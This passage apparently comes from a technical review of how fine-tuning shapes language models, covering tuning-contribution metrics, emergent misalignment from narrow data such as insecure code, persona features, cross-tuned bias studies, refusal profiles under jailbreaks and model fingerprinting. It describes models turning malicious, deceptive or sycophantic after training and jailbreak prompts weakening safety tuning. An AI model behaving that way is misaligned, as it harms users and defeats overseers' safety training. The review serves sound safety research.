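The effects of narrow training can be detectable even when mixed with those of chat tuning. In one test, Minder and colleagues compared the narrowly tuned chat models with the original base models, so the difference also included all of the developer's chat training. GPT-5 identified the false facts about as well as before.

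### How much fine-tuning contributes to one answer

Averaging over thousands of texts also hides which prompts a run affects most. *TuCo* (Nuti, Franzmeyer and Henriques, 2025) measures how much fine-tuning affects a model's response to a single prompt. Its metric, Tuning Contribution (TuCo), requires the weights of both the original and the fine-tuned model.

Each layer of a transformer adds a vector to the activations it receives. Let x be the activation entering layer l as the tuned model reads the prompt. Nuti and colleagues feed x to that layer in both models and split the tuned layer's output into two parts:

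PTC(x, l) = the pretrained layer's output,
FTC(x, l) = the tuned layer's output − the pretrained layer's output.

They add up each part over all layers at the last token of the prompt, and define

TuCo = ‖ΣFTC‖₁ / (‖ΣPTC‖₁ + ‖ΣFTC‖₁),

where ‖v‖₁ is the sum of the absolute values of the numbers in v. If the pretraining parts add up to (6, −2) and the fine-tuning parts to (1, 1), TuCo is 2/(8 + 2) = 0.2. If fine-tuning changed nothing, it is 0. Like a log-likelihood vector, TuCo doesn't depend on sampled answers.

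The formula comes from a theorem that bounds how far apart the two models' final activations can be when the fine-tuning part is small. The bound includes the factor (1 + K)^L, where L is the number of layers and K measures how strongly a layer can magnify a change in its input. With K = 1 and 32 layers, this factor exceeds four billion, so the theorem motivates the formula but provides little information about a real model.

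Nuti and colleagues found more useful support by multiplying the fine-tuning part by a factor α at every layer. An α of 1 gives the tuned model, and they tried values from 0.75 to 1.25. Raising α to 1.25 made Llama 2 13B agree with statements of Christian belief 24% more often. They take this as a sign that the fine-tuning data strongly represented such beliefs. The tuning does affect the model's answers on religion, but that could also be a side effect of training on something else. Choosing the best α for each subject raised average scores on MMLU, the test of exam knowledge, by 1% to 2.7%.

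TuCo is higher on chat than on web text, as expected for models tuned for chat. It distinguished the two with an AUC of at least 0.89 for eight of nine models, and 0.63 for the ninth. Chat tuning therefore changes activations measurably, even though Minder and colleagues could decode almost nothing from the average change.

The main result is that prompts designed to get around a model's safety training lowered TuCo, which was usually lower when the prompts succeeded than when they failed. Using TuCo to tell successful prompts from failed ones gave an AUC above 0.8 in four of six models. This suggests that such prompts work partly by reducing the influence of fine-tuning, and that a trait taught in fine-tuning may be present on one prompt and nearly absent on another.

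TuCo probably understates some effects. Once an early layer has changed the activation, the formula counts the pretrained layers' response to that change as pretraining. Contributions from different layers can also cancel when summed. Nuti and colleagues studied released chat models rather than small runs, but the calculation would be the same. Someone comparing two signatures could compute TuCo for each prompt to see on which prompts the tuned weights have the most influence.

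### Narrow data and broad misalignment

Wu and colleagues suggest that fine-tuning alters local traits and leaves the rest largely intact. The best-known evidence against this is emergent misalignment, in which training on a narrow task makes a model behave badly on unrelated subjects. Betley and colleagues reported in 2025 that GPT-4o gave malicious answers to questions unrelated to programming after they fine-tuned it on programming requests answered with insecure code.

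The dataset had 6,000 examples (Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, 2025, *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*). *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (Schreiber and Goldstein, 2026) reports that 20% of the model's answers were misaligned on eight questions that Betley and colleagues had picked for their interesting results. The fairer estimate is 6%, the rate on 48 questions chosen in advance. A control model tuned on secure code showed no such effect.

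Wang and colleagues, at OpenAI, extended the comparison to eight other fields, including health, law, car maintenance and mathematics. For each field they generated 6,000 questions, each with a correct answer, an obviously wrong one and a subtly wrong one. GPT-4o became broadly misaligned after training on either kind of wrong answer, but not after training on the correct ones. The questions and the number of examples were the same each time, so the answers must be the cause. With the total fixed at 6,000, mild misalignment appeared when a quarter of the health answers were subtly wrong, but in the code dataset it appeared only when three quarters of the examples were insecure.

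Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, ran the broadest controlled test, with eight open-weight models and 13 datasets. They measured eight kinds of bad behaviour, including deception, discrimination and flattery, and left out any test item on the same subject as the training data. If a model showed a behaviour at rate r before tuning and r′ after it, they scored the shift as

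Δ = (r′ − r)/(1 − r),

which is the share of the possible increase that actually occurred. A rise from 0.50 to 0.71, for example, gives a Δ of 0.42. For 12 of the datasets they also trained control models on the same prompts with good answers, and the average shift in these controls was close to zero.

The average Δ for the harmful datasets ranged from 0.565 for Ministral-3-14B to 0.001 for Qwen3.8-27B. Part of Ministral's score may reflect lost ability, since the model also dropped nearly seven points on tests of knowledge, arithmetic and instruction following. Qwen3.8-27B's near-zero score may be due to its unusual architecture. LoRA could reach the attention components in only 16 of its 64 layers, because the other 48 use a different mechanism that the training didn't change. Each combination of model and dataset had only one run, so the ranking doesn't account for variation between runs.

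Schreiber and Goldstein found the effect much less often. They tuned 12 open-weight models on 5,400 examples of insecure code, with secure code as the control, and only two became misaligned in both runs. Those two had more than 200 billion parameters each, and misalignment increased with size overall. Domingues and colleagues saw no clear relation to size, but none of their models had more than 70 billion parameters and most of their data wasn't code. The choice of data probably explains much of the disagreement. When Schreiber and Goldstein used reckless medical advice instead, all 12 models became misaligned, although that advice is also closer in subject to their test questions about safety and harm.

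They also tracked when the misalignment appeared. After eight steps, or about 1,000 examples, DeepSeek-V3.1 had learned at least 93% of the coding task and was no more misaligned than its control, but by the end of the run it was severely misaligned. In the seven code runs that ended in misalignment, the models had learned an average of 93% of the task before the effect became detectable. "Detectable" means statistically significant in a sample of 720 answers, so a weaker effect may have started earlier. With medical advice, misalignment appeared much sooner, after the models had learned an average of 39% of the task. An auditor therefore can't judge whether a run is safe from its size alone, since the same number of examples can be harmless in one field and harmful in another.

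A single misalignment score, like a signature distance, can hide which behaviours changed. Domingues and colleagues compared pairs of tuned models with identical scores on the eight standard questions and found that 68% of the pairs differed by more than 0.20 in Δ on at least one behaviour. Tuning on insecure code gave an average score of zero on those questions across the eight models, but discrimination still rose by 0.18.

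These results rule out the claim that small runs change only traits related to their subject, but they are weaker evidence against the claim that small runs mainly change such traits. Even after training on insecure code, 94% of GPT-4o's answers to the 48 questions were not misaligned, and the controls suggest that training on good answers about a narrow subject rarely causes this misalignment. Such training may still harm other traits, as the maths training by Huan and colleagues harmed instruction following. Domingues and colleagues also review earlier work reporting that small runs can weaken a model's refusals.

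Models can also become misaligned after training on data with no malicious content. Gupta, Nutter and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, trained models on unusual aesthetic preferences or on toilet humour. Afterwards, 5.9% and 4.5% of the coherent answers to the standard questions, respectively, counted as misaligned. They note that these rates are similar to the 4.0% another group measured after training on misaligned code.

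### Why the effect spreads

Wang and colleagues propose that the run amplifies a character the model learned in pretraining. Novels, forums and satire contain many villains and bad advisers. Playing such a character makes wrong answers more probable, which lowers the training loss, but the character also has opinions on many other subjects.

Their evidence comes from a sparse autoencoder, which breaks activations down into many features, only a few of them active at a time. They compared 2.1 million features before and after tuning and looked for those that had become more active. One of these normally responds to toxic speech by morally dubious characters. Its activity perfectly separated their misaligned models from their aligned ones. Adding this feature to the original GPT-4o produced misaligned answers, and subtracting it from the misaligned models suppressed them. Its activity also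 rose when only 5% of the training data was bad, a level at which the misalignment test detected nothing, so it might serve as an early warning.

The autoencoder was biased towards this explanation. Wang and colleagues trained it on GPT-4o's pretraining data, so it would tend to describe any change in terms of features that pretraining had already produced, and could miss a new direction created by the fine-tuning. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) deals with this by extracting the relevant directions before any narrow tuning and comparing their effects with those of random directions.

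Results from open-weight models suggest the same thing. Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, found that misaligned training in four open-weight models amplified features related to sarcasm, deception and manipulation, and suppressed features related to safety and the assistant's identity. When they added a single feature to an aligned model, up to 62% of its answers became misaligned. They also searched a million web documents for the sources of these features and repeatedly found stories about villains and domination. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, report that a model's activations on a test question before narrow tuning can help predict how aligned its answer will be afterwards. This is consistent with the run building on existing dispositions, but many other explanations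 would also predict it.

Schreiber and Goldstein favour a different account, in which the run weakens earlier alignment training. In their experiments, the models that were best aligned at the start lost the most alignment. But a model with a high score has more room to drop, and they acknowledge that the pattern may reflect a general sensitivity to fine-tuning. Wang and colleagues found stronger evidence against this account when they repeated their experiments on a version of GPT-4o that had never had safety training. It became about as misaligned as the standard version.

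Further training quickly removes the visible effect. Wang and colleagues took the GPT-4o model misaligned by insecure code and trained it on secure code for 35 steps of four examples each. Misalignment on their test fell to 0.1%. The same number of steps on correct health advice reduced it to 0.5%, but a model retrained this way remained more likely to write insecure code, so the health advice mainly suppressed the spread of misalignment to other subjects. Dubiński and colleagues likewise found that harmless training can hide misalignment that certain prompts still bring out.

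If the persona account is right, small runs have such wide effects because they only need to make an existing disposition more active, not teach a new one.

### Format and style

Zhou and colleagues proposed a similar idea about ordinary instruction tuning in 2023, after tuning a 65-billion-parameter LLaMA base model on 1,000 carefully chosen examples. The resulting model, LIMA, answered so well that they suggested a model gets nearly all its knowledge and abilities from pretraining, and that alignment mainly teaches it which format to use with users. They called this the "superficial alignment hypothesis".

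*The Imitation Game* found that a tuned model mostly chooses tokens its starting model already preferred. Kopiczko and colleagues traced much of the benefit of repeated training to models learning to finish their answers. Even in harmful runs, style may account for most of the change. Schreiber and Goldstein cite a study by Arnold and Lörch in which alignment made up only about 3% of the total shift in behaviour, and deteriorated after the changes in style and persona had peaked.

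Minder and colleagues noticed an especially clear case of a model learning form without substance. When they typed "Tell me about this image" without attaching one, the starting model usually declined, but the models tuned on image descriptions often described one anyway, on the subject of their training data.

The main evidence against the hypothesis comes from the controls for emergent misalignment. Correct and incorrect advice with the same layout and length can have opposite effects on a model's behaviour. The styles don't match perfectly, because the obviously wrong answers of Wang and colleagues were often cartoonish, and models trained on them gave more absurd answers. But the subtly wrong answers read like normal advice and caused slightly more misalignment, so style is unlikely to be the main cause. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* also reports a test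 that separates persona from style, which earlier work on activations had found entangled.

The false-fact models are a problem for the other half of the hypothesis, since they learned information that pretraining couldn't have given them. But this took 40,000 documents, and models trained on fewer learned the facts less well, so the hypothesis may hold better for small runs than for large ones. A more accurate version would be that small runs mostly select among things a model can already do. These include using a particular format and adopting a persona, but a change of persona is hardly superficial.

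Mahapatra (2026), in *From Context Shift to Stylistic Collapse*, measured how much tuning affects style by counting 24 features, including headers, bullet points, semicolons and phrases such as "delve into", in 1,000 outputs from each model. A feature's amplification ratio is its rate per 1,000 words divided by its rate in a large body of mostly human text, so a ratio of 3 means the model uses it three times as often. This table shows the average ratio for four base models and their instruction-tuned versions.

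| Model | Base | Instruction-tuned | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-1B | 8.1 | 104.6 | 0.26 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 4.0 | 10.9 | 0.26 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 12.4 | 10.6 | 0.89 |
| Mistral 7B | 2.9 | 7.0 | 0.46 |

The average distortion of style more than doubled with alignment training in three of the four pairs. Mahapatra concludes that alignment training doesn't make the distortion worse, because none of the differences is statistically significant. This doesn't follow, because a few extreme features dominate the averages and left the test little chance of confirming an increase. The tuned OLMo model, for example, used headers about 2,100 times as often as the reference text. If its average of 104.6 covers all 24 features, headers account for more than four fifths of it, and the average without them would be about 18.

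Even before instruction tuning, the base Llama 3.1 8B used "delve into" about 178 times as often as the reference text. The reference text for the Llama models was the Pile, which predates ChatGPT, so the model may have picked up the phrase from chatbot prose in its newer pretraining data. A stylistic habit in a tuned model may therefore come from pretraining, and attributing it to fine-tuning requires the same count on the starting model. The tuned models here had gone through full instruction tuning. A study of small runs would do better to compare each feature separately, on the same prompts before and after tuning, than to average such uneven ratios.

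## Separating inherited traits from those the fine-tune taught

Testing a model before and after fine-tuning shows whether a trait was already visible, but not where it came from. If the trait appears only after tuning, the training data may have taught it, or the starting model may have had a latent disposition that almost any training would have brought out. If the trait appears in both tests, the model may have inherited it from pretraining, but the fine-tuning data might also have taught it to a model that lacked it.

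### Two ambiguous comparisons

Bladon and Bent (2026), in *It's the Humans, Not the Data*, compared the base and chat versions of seven models. They described disputes between two countries to each model, asked which country had acted more justifiably, and measured the preference in log-odds, where 0 is neutral. Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 had a preference for China of −0.15 as a base model and +2.91 as a chat model, or odds of about 18 to 1 in China's favour. Six of the seven base models were close to neutral, and Bladon and Bent conclude that geopolitical bias originates in post-training.

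The test worked as intended on the Qwen base model, which put nearly all its probability on the two permitted answers. But a neutral base model can still have a latent preference, as Bladon and Bent acknowledge. Alibaba's post-training data may have favoured China, or the data may have been neutral and learning to answer as an assistant may have brought out a preference the model had absorbed from Chinese text. In six of the seven families, post-training moved the model in the direction one would expect from the developer's country. That fits either explanation, because a developer's country probably influences both its pretraining text and its post-training data. A better test would be to apply Alibaba's post-training to another developer's base model, which should acquire the preference too if the data taught it.

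When the pretraining and fine-tuning data favour the same opinions, it is hard to tell whether a fine-tuned model inherited them. In *What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?*, Ceron, Nikolaev and colleagues (2025) measured the stances of OLMo-3-7B on eight policy issues, such as welfare and migration, at each stage of its training. The base model and its later versions leaned the same way and differed only in how strongly. Across the eight issues, the base model's stances correlated at 0.91 to 0.92 with those in its pretraining data, which looks like inheritance. But the fine-tuning data leaned the same way as the pretraining data on all eight issues, and more heavily. It contained about six left-leaning documents for every right-leaning one, compared with fewer than two in the pretraining data. Fine-tuning on it might therefore have given even a neutral model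 the same opinions.

### Crossing base models with datasets

A crossed design deals with both problems by tuning every base model on every dataset. Itzhak, Belinkov and Stanovsky (2025), in *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning*, call this cross-tuning. The smallest version has two base models and two instruction datasets.

| Base model | Tuned on Tulu-2 | Tuned on Flan |
|---|---|---|
| OLMo-7B | OLMo-Tulu | OLMo-Flan |
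| T5-11B | T5-Tulu | T5-Flan |

Models fine-tuned on the same dataset should score similarly on a trait the data taught, and models with the same base should score similarly on a trait they inherited. The average difference in scores between the two base models, across all datasets, measures the base model's effect, and the dataset's effect is measured the same way by comparing datasets across base models. There may also be an interaction, in which the same dataset affects the two base models differently. Repeating each combination of base model and dataset with several random seeds shows how much the scores vary by chance.

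The LLM DNA experiment by Wu and colleagues fills one cell of such a table. Harada and colleagues filled a much larger table and found that their tuned models grouped by base model, which is the best evidence from a crossed design with small runs. However, this grouping concerns the probabilities that models assign to test questions, and it doesn't show where any particular trait came from.

### Cognitive biases in cross-tuned models

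Itzhak and colleagues tested language models for 32 cognitive biases, which are systematic errors of judgement that psychologists have described in people. They fine-tuned the models on either Tulu-2, which consists of conversations with an assistant, or Flan, which covers more than 1,000 language-processing tasks. They used three random seeds for each combination of base model and dataset, which produced 12 tuned models.

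Each test compares a model's answers to two versions of a question. In the anchoring test, for example, the model decides what share of a company's testing equipment to allocate to a project. One version first asks whether the share should be more than 74%, and a biased model then gives a higher answer. The bias score is the difference between the two answers, scaled to between −1 and 1. A score of 0 means no bias, and a negative score means the model errs in the opposite direction.

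Some biases followed the base model and others followed the fine-tuning data. This table shows average scores for belief bias (judging a logically valid argument by whether its conclusion is believable) and loss aversion (giving losses more weight than equal gains).

| Base model | Belief bias, Tulu-2 | Belief bias, Flan | Loss aversion, Tulu-2 | Loss aversion, Flan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-7B | −0.20 | −0.23 | 0.19 | −0.09 |
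| T5-11B | 0.08 | 0.10 | 0.17 | −0.02 |

Belief bias after tuning depended far more on the base model than on the dataset, although both models started near zero (0.04 for OLMo and −0.03 for T5). With either dataset, OLMo became negative and T5 became slightly positive. The base model's effect is 0.31, about seven times its standard error, and the dataset's effect is almost zero. A before-and-after comparison on OLMo alone would wrongly suggest that the data taught it a negative bias.

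Loss aversion, by contrast, depended on the fine-tuning dataset. Both base models showed it after training on Tulu-2, and neither did after training on Flan. The dataset's effect is 0.24, or about four standard errors. But OLMo's developer had also tuned the model on Tulu-2, updating every weight, and that version scored −0.02, so the effect may depend on the training method.

Fine-tuning can also change an inherited trait substantially. On logically invalid arguments, belief bias rose from 0.00 to 0.53 in the developer's version of OLMo and from 0.03 to 0.39 in the developer's T5. On valid arguments, it rose from −0.03 to 0.50 in the developer's T5. A user would surely notice such a change, wherever the disposition came from.

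### How strongly the models cluster

To compare all 32 biases at once, Itzhak and colleagues represented each model as a vector of bias scores. They then used the silhouette score to measure how well the vectors group by base model or by dataset. For each model, let a be its average distance to the others in its group and b its average distance to the models in the other group. Its silhouette is

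s = (b − a) / max(a, b),

and the score for a grouping is the average over all models. It is near 1 for tight, well-separated groups, near 0 for overlapping ones, and negative if models tend to be closer to the wrong group. The second column of results uses vectors of about 6,000 numbers, with a separate score for each scenario in most of the tests.

| Grouping | One score per bias | One score per scenario |
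|---|---|---|
| By base model | 0.104 | 0.066 |
| By instruction dataset | 0.028 | 0.034 |
| At random | 0.014 | 0.006 |

Grouping models by base worked better than grouping them by dataset at both levels of detail, and Itzhak and colleagues conclude that biases come mainly from pretraining. The ranking is convincing, but a silhouette of 0.104 is low. Models with the same base were only about 11% closer than models with different bases, with average distances of 1.18 and 1.33. Grouping by dataset was also statistically significant at the scenario level.

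Itzhak and colleagues also report that grouping by base model did better than K-means, an algorithm that looks for the best grouping without using the labels. But the two tied on the silhouette score for whole biases. Where the base-model grouping had less spread within groups, a typical K-means run had probably stopped at a poor solution, since K-means is designed to minimise that spread.

The published scores of the 12 models make it possible to split their total variation into four parts.

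| Source of variation | Share of variation | Expected by chance |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | 20% | 9% |
| Instruction dataset | 13% | 9% |
| Interaction | 11% | 9% |
| Random seed | 56% | 73% |

More than half the variation was therefore between models with the same base and the same data. The base model had a larger effect than the dataset on 18 of the 32 biases and a smaller one on 13, with one tie. Many of those differences are too small to interpret individually, but they don't support a general rule that fine-tuning leaves biases unchanged.

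Part of the noise may come from Itzhak and colleagues using LoRA and cutting Flan from 15 million examples to 350,000 to save computing time. Their tuned models kept at least 85% of the original models' gains on MMLU, a test of exam knowledge, but reproduced the biases less well. Averaged over the three seeds, their bias scores correlated with the original scores at only 0.49 for OLMo and 0.59 for T5. Belief bias in T5 reached 0.10 instead of 0.50. Either the smaller dataset or LoRA could be responsible.

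"Pretraining" in this comparison also includes differences in architecture, size, tokenizer and pretraining text, any of which could make T5's and OLMo's biases differ. Their fine-tuning schedules differed as well. T5 trained for about 16,000 steps with 64 examples each, and OLMo for about 5,500 steps with 128, so T5 saw about 45% more examples.

Itzhak and colleagues repeated the analysis on a more similar pair of base models, Llama2-7B and Mistral-7B, using six fully tuned versions that other groups had released. The silhouette score was 0.096 when the models were grouped by base model and 0.014 when they were grouped by dataset. Neither score was statistically significant, but the test could not have produced a significant result, because there are only ten ways to divide six models into two groups of three and the lowest possible p-value is therefore 0.1. A bigger problem is that one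 group had tuned all three Mistral models and other groups had tuned the Llama ones, so a difference in training methods would look the same as a difference between base models.

### Models with the same architecture and different pretraining runs

A much larger experiment removes the difference in architecture. Chang, Kuo and colleagues (2026), in *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks*, used a public collection of 1-billion-parameter models pretrained on 25 data recipes (a recipe is a source of text plus the rules for filtering and mixing it), with three random seeds per recipe. They gave all 75 base models the same post-training twice, changing only the order of the examples, producing 150 models.

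They sent each model 3,212 harmful requests, collected 20 answers to each, and used a classifier to decide which answers were refusals. This gave every model a profile of 3,212 refusal rates. They then calculated the correlation between the profiles of each pair of models and used Spearman's correction to remove the effect of sampling noise.

| What the two models share | Average correlation |
|---|---|
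| Pretraining run | 0.984 |
| Data recipe, but not the run | 0.811 |
| Neither | 0.779 |

A new pretraining run lowered the correlation by 0.173, and changing the data as well lowered it by only another 0.032. The order was the same for all 25 recipes. So differences in which requests two models refused usually came from their separate pretraining runs, even when both runs used the same data.

However, most of the profile was common to all 150 models. Suppose each profile is the sum of four independent parts: one shared by all models, one shared by models with the same recipe, one shared by models from the same run, and one that depends on the order of the post-training examples. The correlation between two models' profiles is then the share of the variation they have in common. About 78% of the variation would be common to every model, 3% would come from the recipe, 17% from the run and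 2% from the order of examples. The common part presumably includes how hard it is for any model to recognise each request as harmful, and whatever the shared post-training taught.

The result doesn't seem to depend on the classifier, the size of the models or the safety data. The classifier missed many refusals, but when two of the researchers labelled 1,200 answers themselves, models from the same run still agreed more closely than models from different runs. The drop in correlation between runs was larger at 150 and 300 million parameters than at 1 billion. The drop barely changed (0.178 instead of 0.175) when Chang and colleagues replaced the safety examples in the fine-tuning data with examples from other sources. On 1,774 harmless prompts, the correlation was also higher within a run (0.988) than between runs (0.851).

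Chang and colleagues then tested whether the random seed itself explains why models from the same run are similar. They repeated one pretraining run twice with its original seed, so all three runs had identical starting weights and saw the data in the same order. But graphics processors don't always add numbers in the same order, and the resulting rounding differences grew during training. By the end, the weights of a repeat and its original were 94% as far apart as those of two runs with different seeds. After post-training, models from these repeated runs had an average correlation of 0.844, much nearer to the 0.814 for different seeds than to the 0.985 for models from a single run. So the similarity depends on inheriting the same finished weights, which matters for methods that try to identify a model by its seed.

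A refusal profile can also identify the run that a model came from. Chang and colleagues took one model from each of the 75 runs as a reference and matched the other models to the reference with the most similar profile. All 75 matches were correct, and 98% were correct when they used only 50 randomly chosen requests. They identified the data recipe of an unfamiliar run in only 24 of 50 cases, though guessing would get about two. The models in each matching pair had received the same post-training examples, so these results don't show that the method would still work after different fine-tuning.

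The post-training consisted of SFT on 866,138 examples, with two passes through the data, followed by training on 378,301 pairs of answers, one better than the other. The SFT data alone was more than 40 times the upper limit for a small run. Differences between pretraining runs survived this, so a small run on ordinary data would probably leave them in place too. But a small run that trains a model to comply with harmful requests might change the profile more than a large general one does. The experiment can't settle this, because all the main models had the same post-training data.

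### Pattern and level

A correlation between two models' profiles compares a trait's pattern (how it varies across prompts) but not its level (its average over all prompts). Suppose model A refuses three requests 90%, 60% and 30% of the time, and model B refuses them 70%, 40% and 10% of the time. Their correlation is 1, although B refuses each request 20 percentage points less often. A model with rates of 30%, 60% and 90% has the same level as A but the opposite pattern.

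If x and y are two models' scores on n prompts, with averages x̄ and ȳ, then

Σ(xᵢ − yᵢ)² = n(x̄ − ȳ)² + Σ[(xᵢ − x̄) − (yᵢ − ȳ)]².

The first term on the right is the difference in level, and the second is the difference in how the scores vary around their averages. A signature distance adds the two, but they are easy to report separately for a trait with a score on each prompt.

A model's overall refusal rate and its pattern of refusals can have different causes. Chang and colleagues also broke down the variation in overall refusal rates between models. The table compares that breakdown with the one for refusal patterns, leaving out the part of the pattern common to every model.

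| Source of differences between models | Pattern | Level |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining data recipe | 14% | 49% |
| Pretraining run | 78% | 32% |
| Order of post-training examples | 7% | 19% |

Which requests a model refuses depends on its pretraining run, while how often it refuses depends much more on the pretraining data. The estimate for refusal rate is imprecise, though. The 95% interval for the share of variation due to the data recipe runs from 12% to 70%, so the data may not matter more than the run. Measuring a recipe's refusal rate also takes several runs. Chang and colleagues misjudged which of two recipes led to fewer refusals 23% of the time when they compared one model from each.

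The level may depend especially on the final pretraining data. In *Similar Models Learn Differently*, Lu, Tang and Cavallaro (2026) continued pretraining a partly pretrained OLMo-2-1B in six branches, each on 500 million tokens from a different source, such as web text, mathematics or discussions of harmful scenarios and safe responses. All six then had the same SFT on 100,000 examples and the same training on 60,000 pairs of preferred and rejected answers.

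After SFT, the web-text and safety-text branches refused harmful requests about equally often. Later preference training unrelated to safety reduced refusals by 32.2 percentage points in the web-text branch but by only 24.0 in the safety-text branch. The safety text had left a difference that didn't show in refusal rates right after SFT.

Most of this protection disappeared when ordinary web text followed the safety text. The protection was also smaller when the model had already had more pretraining. It was 9.1 points (measured on a slightly different set of prompts) when the 500 million tokens added 1% to the earlier pretraining, and about half a point when they added 0.0125%. A developer who adds a little safety text to a model already trained on trillions of tokens may therefore see no benefit. The safety-text branch also refused more harmless requests, so it had retained a general tendency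 to refuse rather than a better ability to distinguish harmful requests from harmless ones.

### Personality, flattery and politics

Several studies from 2026 trace other traits through training. They follow each model from one training stage to the next but don't fine-tune different base models on the same set of datasets, so they are better at showing which traits existed before fine-tuning than what caused the final behaviour.

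In *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining*, Moskvoretskii, Glandorf and colleagues (2026) studied four traits in OLMo-3-7B: evil, sycophancy (agreeing with users even when they are wrong), impoliteness and humour. For each trait, they had the model write text that showed it and text that showed its opposite, then subtracted the average activations of the second from those of the first. Adding the resulting persona vector to the model's activations strengthens the trait. They could extract usable vectors after only 0.22% of pretraining, and vectors from the base model still worked on the finished chat model. Results were similar for a second model, Apertus-8B.

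They conclude that pretraining creates the persona and that post-training "only tunes its volume". Most of the reduction in evil and sycophancy came from preference training, while SFT reduced only impoliteness. A vector that can make a model evil shows that the model can represent evil, but it doesn't show that the model's ordinary behaviour comes from pretraining. The vectors also changed considerably, and the earliest had a cosine similarity of only about 0.3 with those from the end of pretraining.

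*The Assistant Axis* (2026) took a direction associated with the assistant character from the tuned versions of Gemma 2 27B and Llama 3.1 70B and added it to their base models. The base models then tended to generate self-descriptions of friendly, kind or helpful people. This suggests that tuning built the assistant partly from human characters in the pretraining text and added other associations later, such as being an AI.

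*Tracing mechanisms of sycophantic agreement in language models* (2026) gives more detailed evidence about sycophancy. It compared attention heads, the components that move information between tokens, in the base and tuned versions of a model. Heads that carry a user's stated opinion already existed in the base model. In the ten that were strongest after tuning, the average effect rose from 0.051 to 0.116. That probably overstates the increase, because choosing heads by their strength in the tuned model favours those that happened to grow. Across all the heads in the same early group, the effect grew by about a third. The heads that retrieve the answer to a question hardly changed.

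Tuning may remove the visible signs of a model's political leaning. *The Neutral Mask* (2026) identified five features in a model's activations that respond to recognisable political content. These were sometimes active in the base model, but none was active on any of the 84 test prompts after tuning. The paper nevertheless argues that alignment training leaves the model's partisan structure intact. If so, neither ordinary questions nor these five features would reveal it.

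### A crossed test for a small run

An experiment could apply the same approach to a small run with the public models from the study by Chang and colleagues. Two data recipes, two pretraining runs of each and two fine-tuning datasets of 1,000 examples give eight combinations, and three seeds for each would make 24 models. One dataset should be likely to teach the trait under study, and the other should match its length and format without teaching the trait. All the models should have the same learning rate and number of steps, unlike OLMo and T5 in the experiment by Itzhak and colleagues.

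Including two runs of each recipe separates the effect of the pretraining data from the effect of the particular run. With only one recipe, both base models would have any trait that the recipe's data reliably produces, and the trait would wrongly seem unrelated to pretraining. A quirk of a single run could look like an effect of the data if there were two recipes with only one run each.

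## Testing whether identifying marks outlast fine-tuning

Developers who publish a model's weights sometimes suspect that another company has fine-tuned their model and presented it as its own. To check, they look for a fingerprint, a measurable property of the suspect model that shows which model it came from. A fingerprint can be natural, meaning that it arises in ordinary training, or inserted, meaning that the developer trains or edits secret responses into the model before releasing it. Researchers studying both kinds have measured many models before and after fine-tuning, so their results are also evidence about what fine-tuning leaves in place.

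### How a fingerprint test works

The investigator measures the same property in the original model and the suspect, and calculates a similarity score. The investigator then calculates the same score for models known to be unrelated, and sets a threshold above all or nearly all of those scores. A suspect that scores above the threshold counts as a descendant. Lowering the threshold misses fewer descendants but wrongly flags more unrelated models. The classifier that detects related models from LLM DNA works in much the same way, except that it learns its threshold from examples.

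*TokenPrint* (Wu, Zhao and Chen, 2026) shows how much the results depend on the comparison models. Wu, Zhao and Chen gave 32 models the same 250 factual prompts and recorded the 20 next tokens that each model ranked highest near its final layer. Their overlap score is the number of tokens two lists share divided by the number of distinct tokens across both. Two lists that share 11 tokens score 11/29, or 0.38.

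| Relationship | Pairs | Average overlap |
|---|---|---|
| Same training data, no shared weights | 3 | 0.48 |
| Fine-tuned model and its base | 3 | 0.39 |
| Same family, different size | 36 | 0.38 |
| Same developer, next generation | 30 | 0.37 |
| No documented relationship | 418 | 0.22 |

The pairs in the first row are Pythia models of different sizes, trained separately on the same text. These pairs were more alike than pairs of a fine-tuned model and its base, although correcting for shared vocabulary narrows the gap to 0.35 versus 0.33. A high score can therefore come from shared training data instead of shared ancestry.

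The categories also overlap, so Wu, Zhao and Chen rank the candidates instead of setting a threshold for individual pairs. For five models that DeepSeek had trained on answers from its R1 reasoning model, the true base ranked first once and second four times, each of those four times behind a close relative.

*AWM* (Zeng et al., 2026) used models' weight matrices to separate 60 related pairs of models from 90 unrelated pairs without an error. But with no errors in 90 independent comparisons, the true rate of false matches could still be about 3%. At that rate, an auditor who compared one suspect model with 1,000 possible originals would get about 30 false matches.

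### Llama-2-7B after further training

Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026) compared Meta's Llama-2-7B with six public models that descend from it in *AttnDiff*. Their method examines attention, which relates each token to earlier ones. They wrote 60 pairs of prompts that differ by one word, such as "never" or "always" in a sentence about parallel lines intersecting. For each pair, they subtracted one prompt's attention pattern from the other's and kept the three largest singular values of the difference, which summarise its main structure. The AttnDiff score measures how similarly two models' summaries vary across the 60 pairs, and is 1 for a perfect match.

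The table also includes three older measures:

- **Parameters** is the cosine similarity between the two models' weights, with each model's weights laid out as one long vector.
- **Logits** measures how well combinations of the original model's raw token scores can reproduce the suspect's, with 1 for a perfect fit.
- **Text** is the cosine similarity between vectors computed from the two models' written answers.

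| Descendant | Further training, in tokens | Parameters | Logits | Text | AttnDiff |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-Finance | 5 million | 0.998 | 1.000 | 0.899 | 0.999 |
| Vicuna 1.5 | 370 million | 0.999 | 1.000 | 0.729 | 0.999 |
| WizardMath | 1.8 billion | 0.997 | 1.000 | 0.769 | 0.999 |
| Chinese-LLaMA-2 | 13 billion | 0.939 | 0.703 | 0.872 | 0.996 |
| CodeLlama | 500 billion | 0.530 | 0.783 | 0.956 | 0.989 |
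| Llemma | 700 billion | 0.505 | 0.637 | 0.900 | 0.986 |

Only the first row is close to a small run, since 20,000 examples of 250 tokens each come to 5 million tokens. Parameter similarity stayed above 0.99 through 1.8 billion tokens and fell to about 0.5 after 500 to 700 billion. If the change is perpendicular to the original weights, a similarity of 0.998 means the change is about 6% as long as the original vector, and a similarity of 0.53 means it is 1.6 times as long. The exact figures depend on the implementation; another group calculated 0.686 for CodeLlama.

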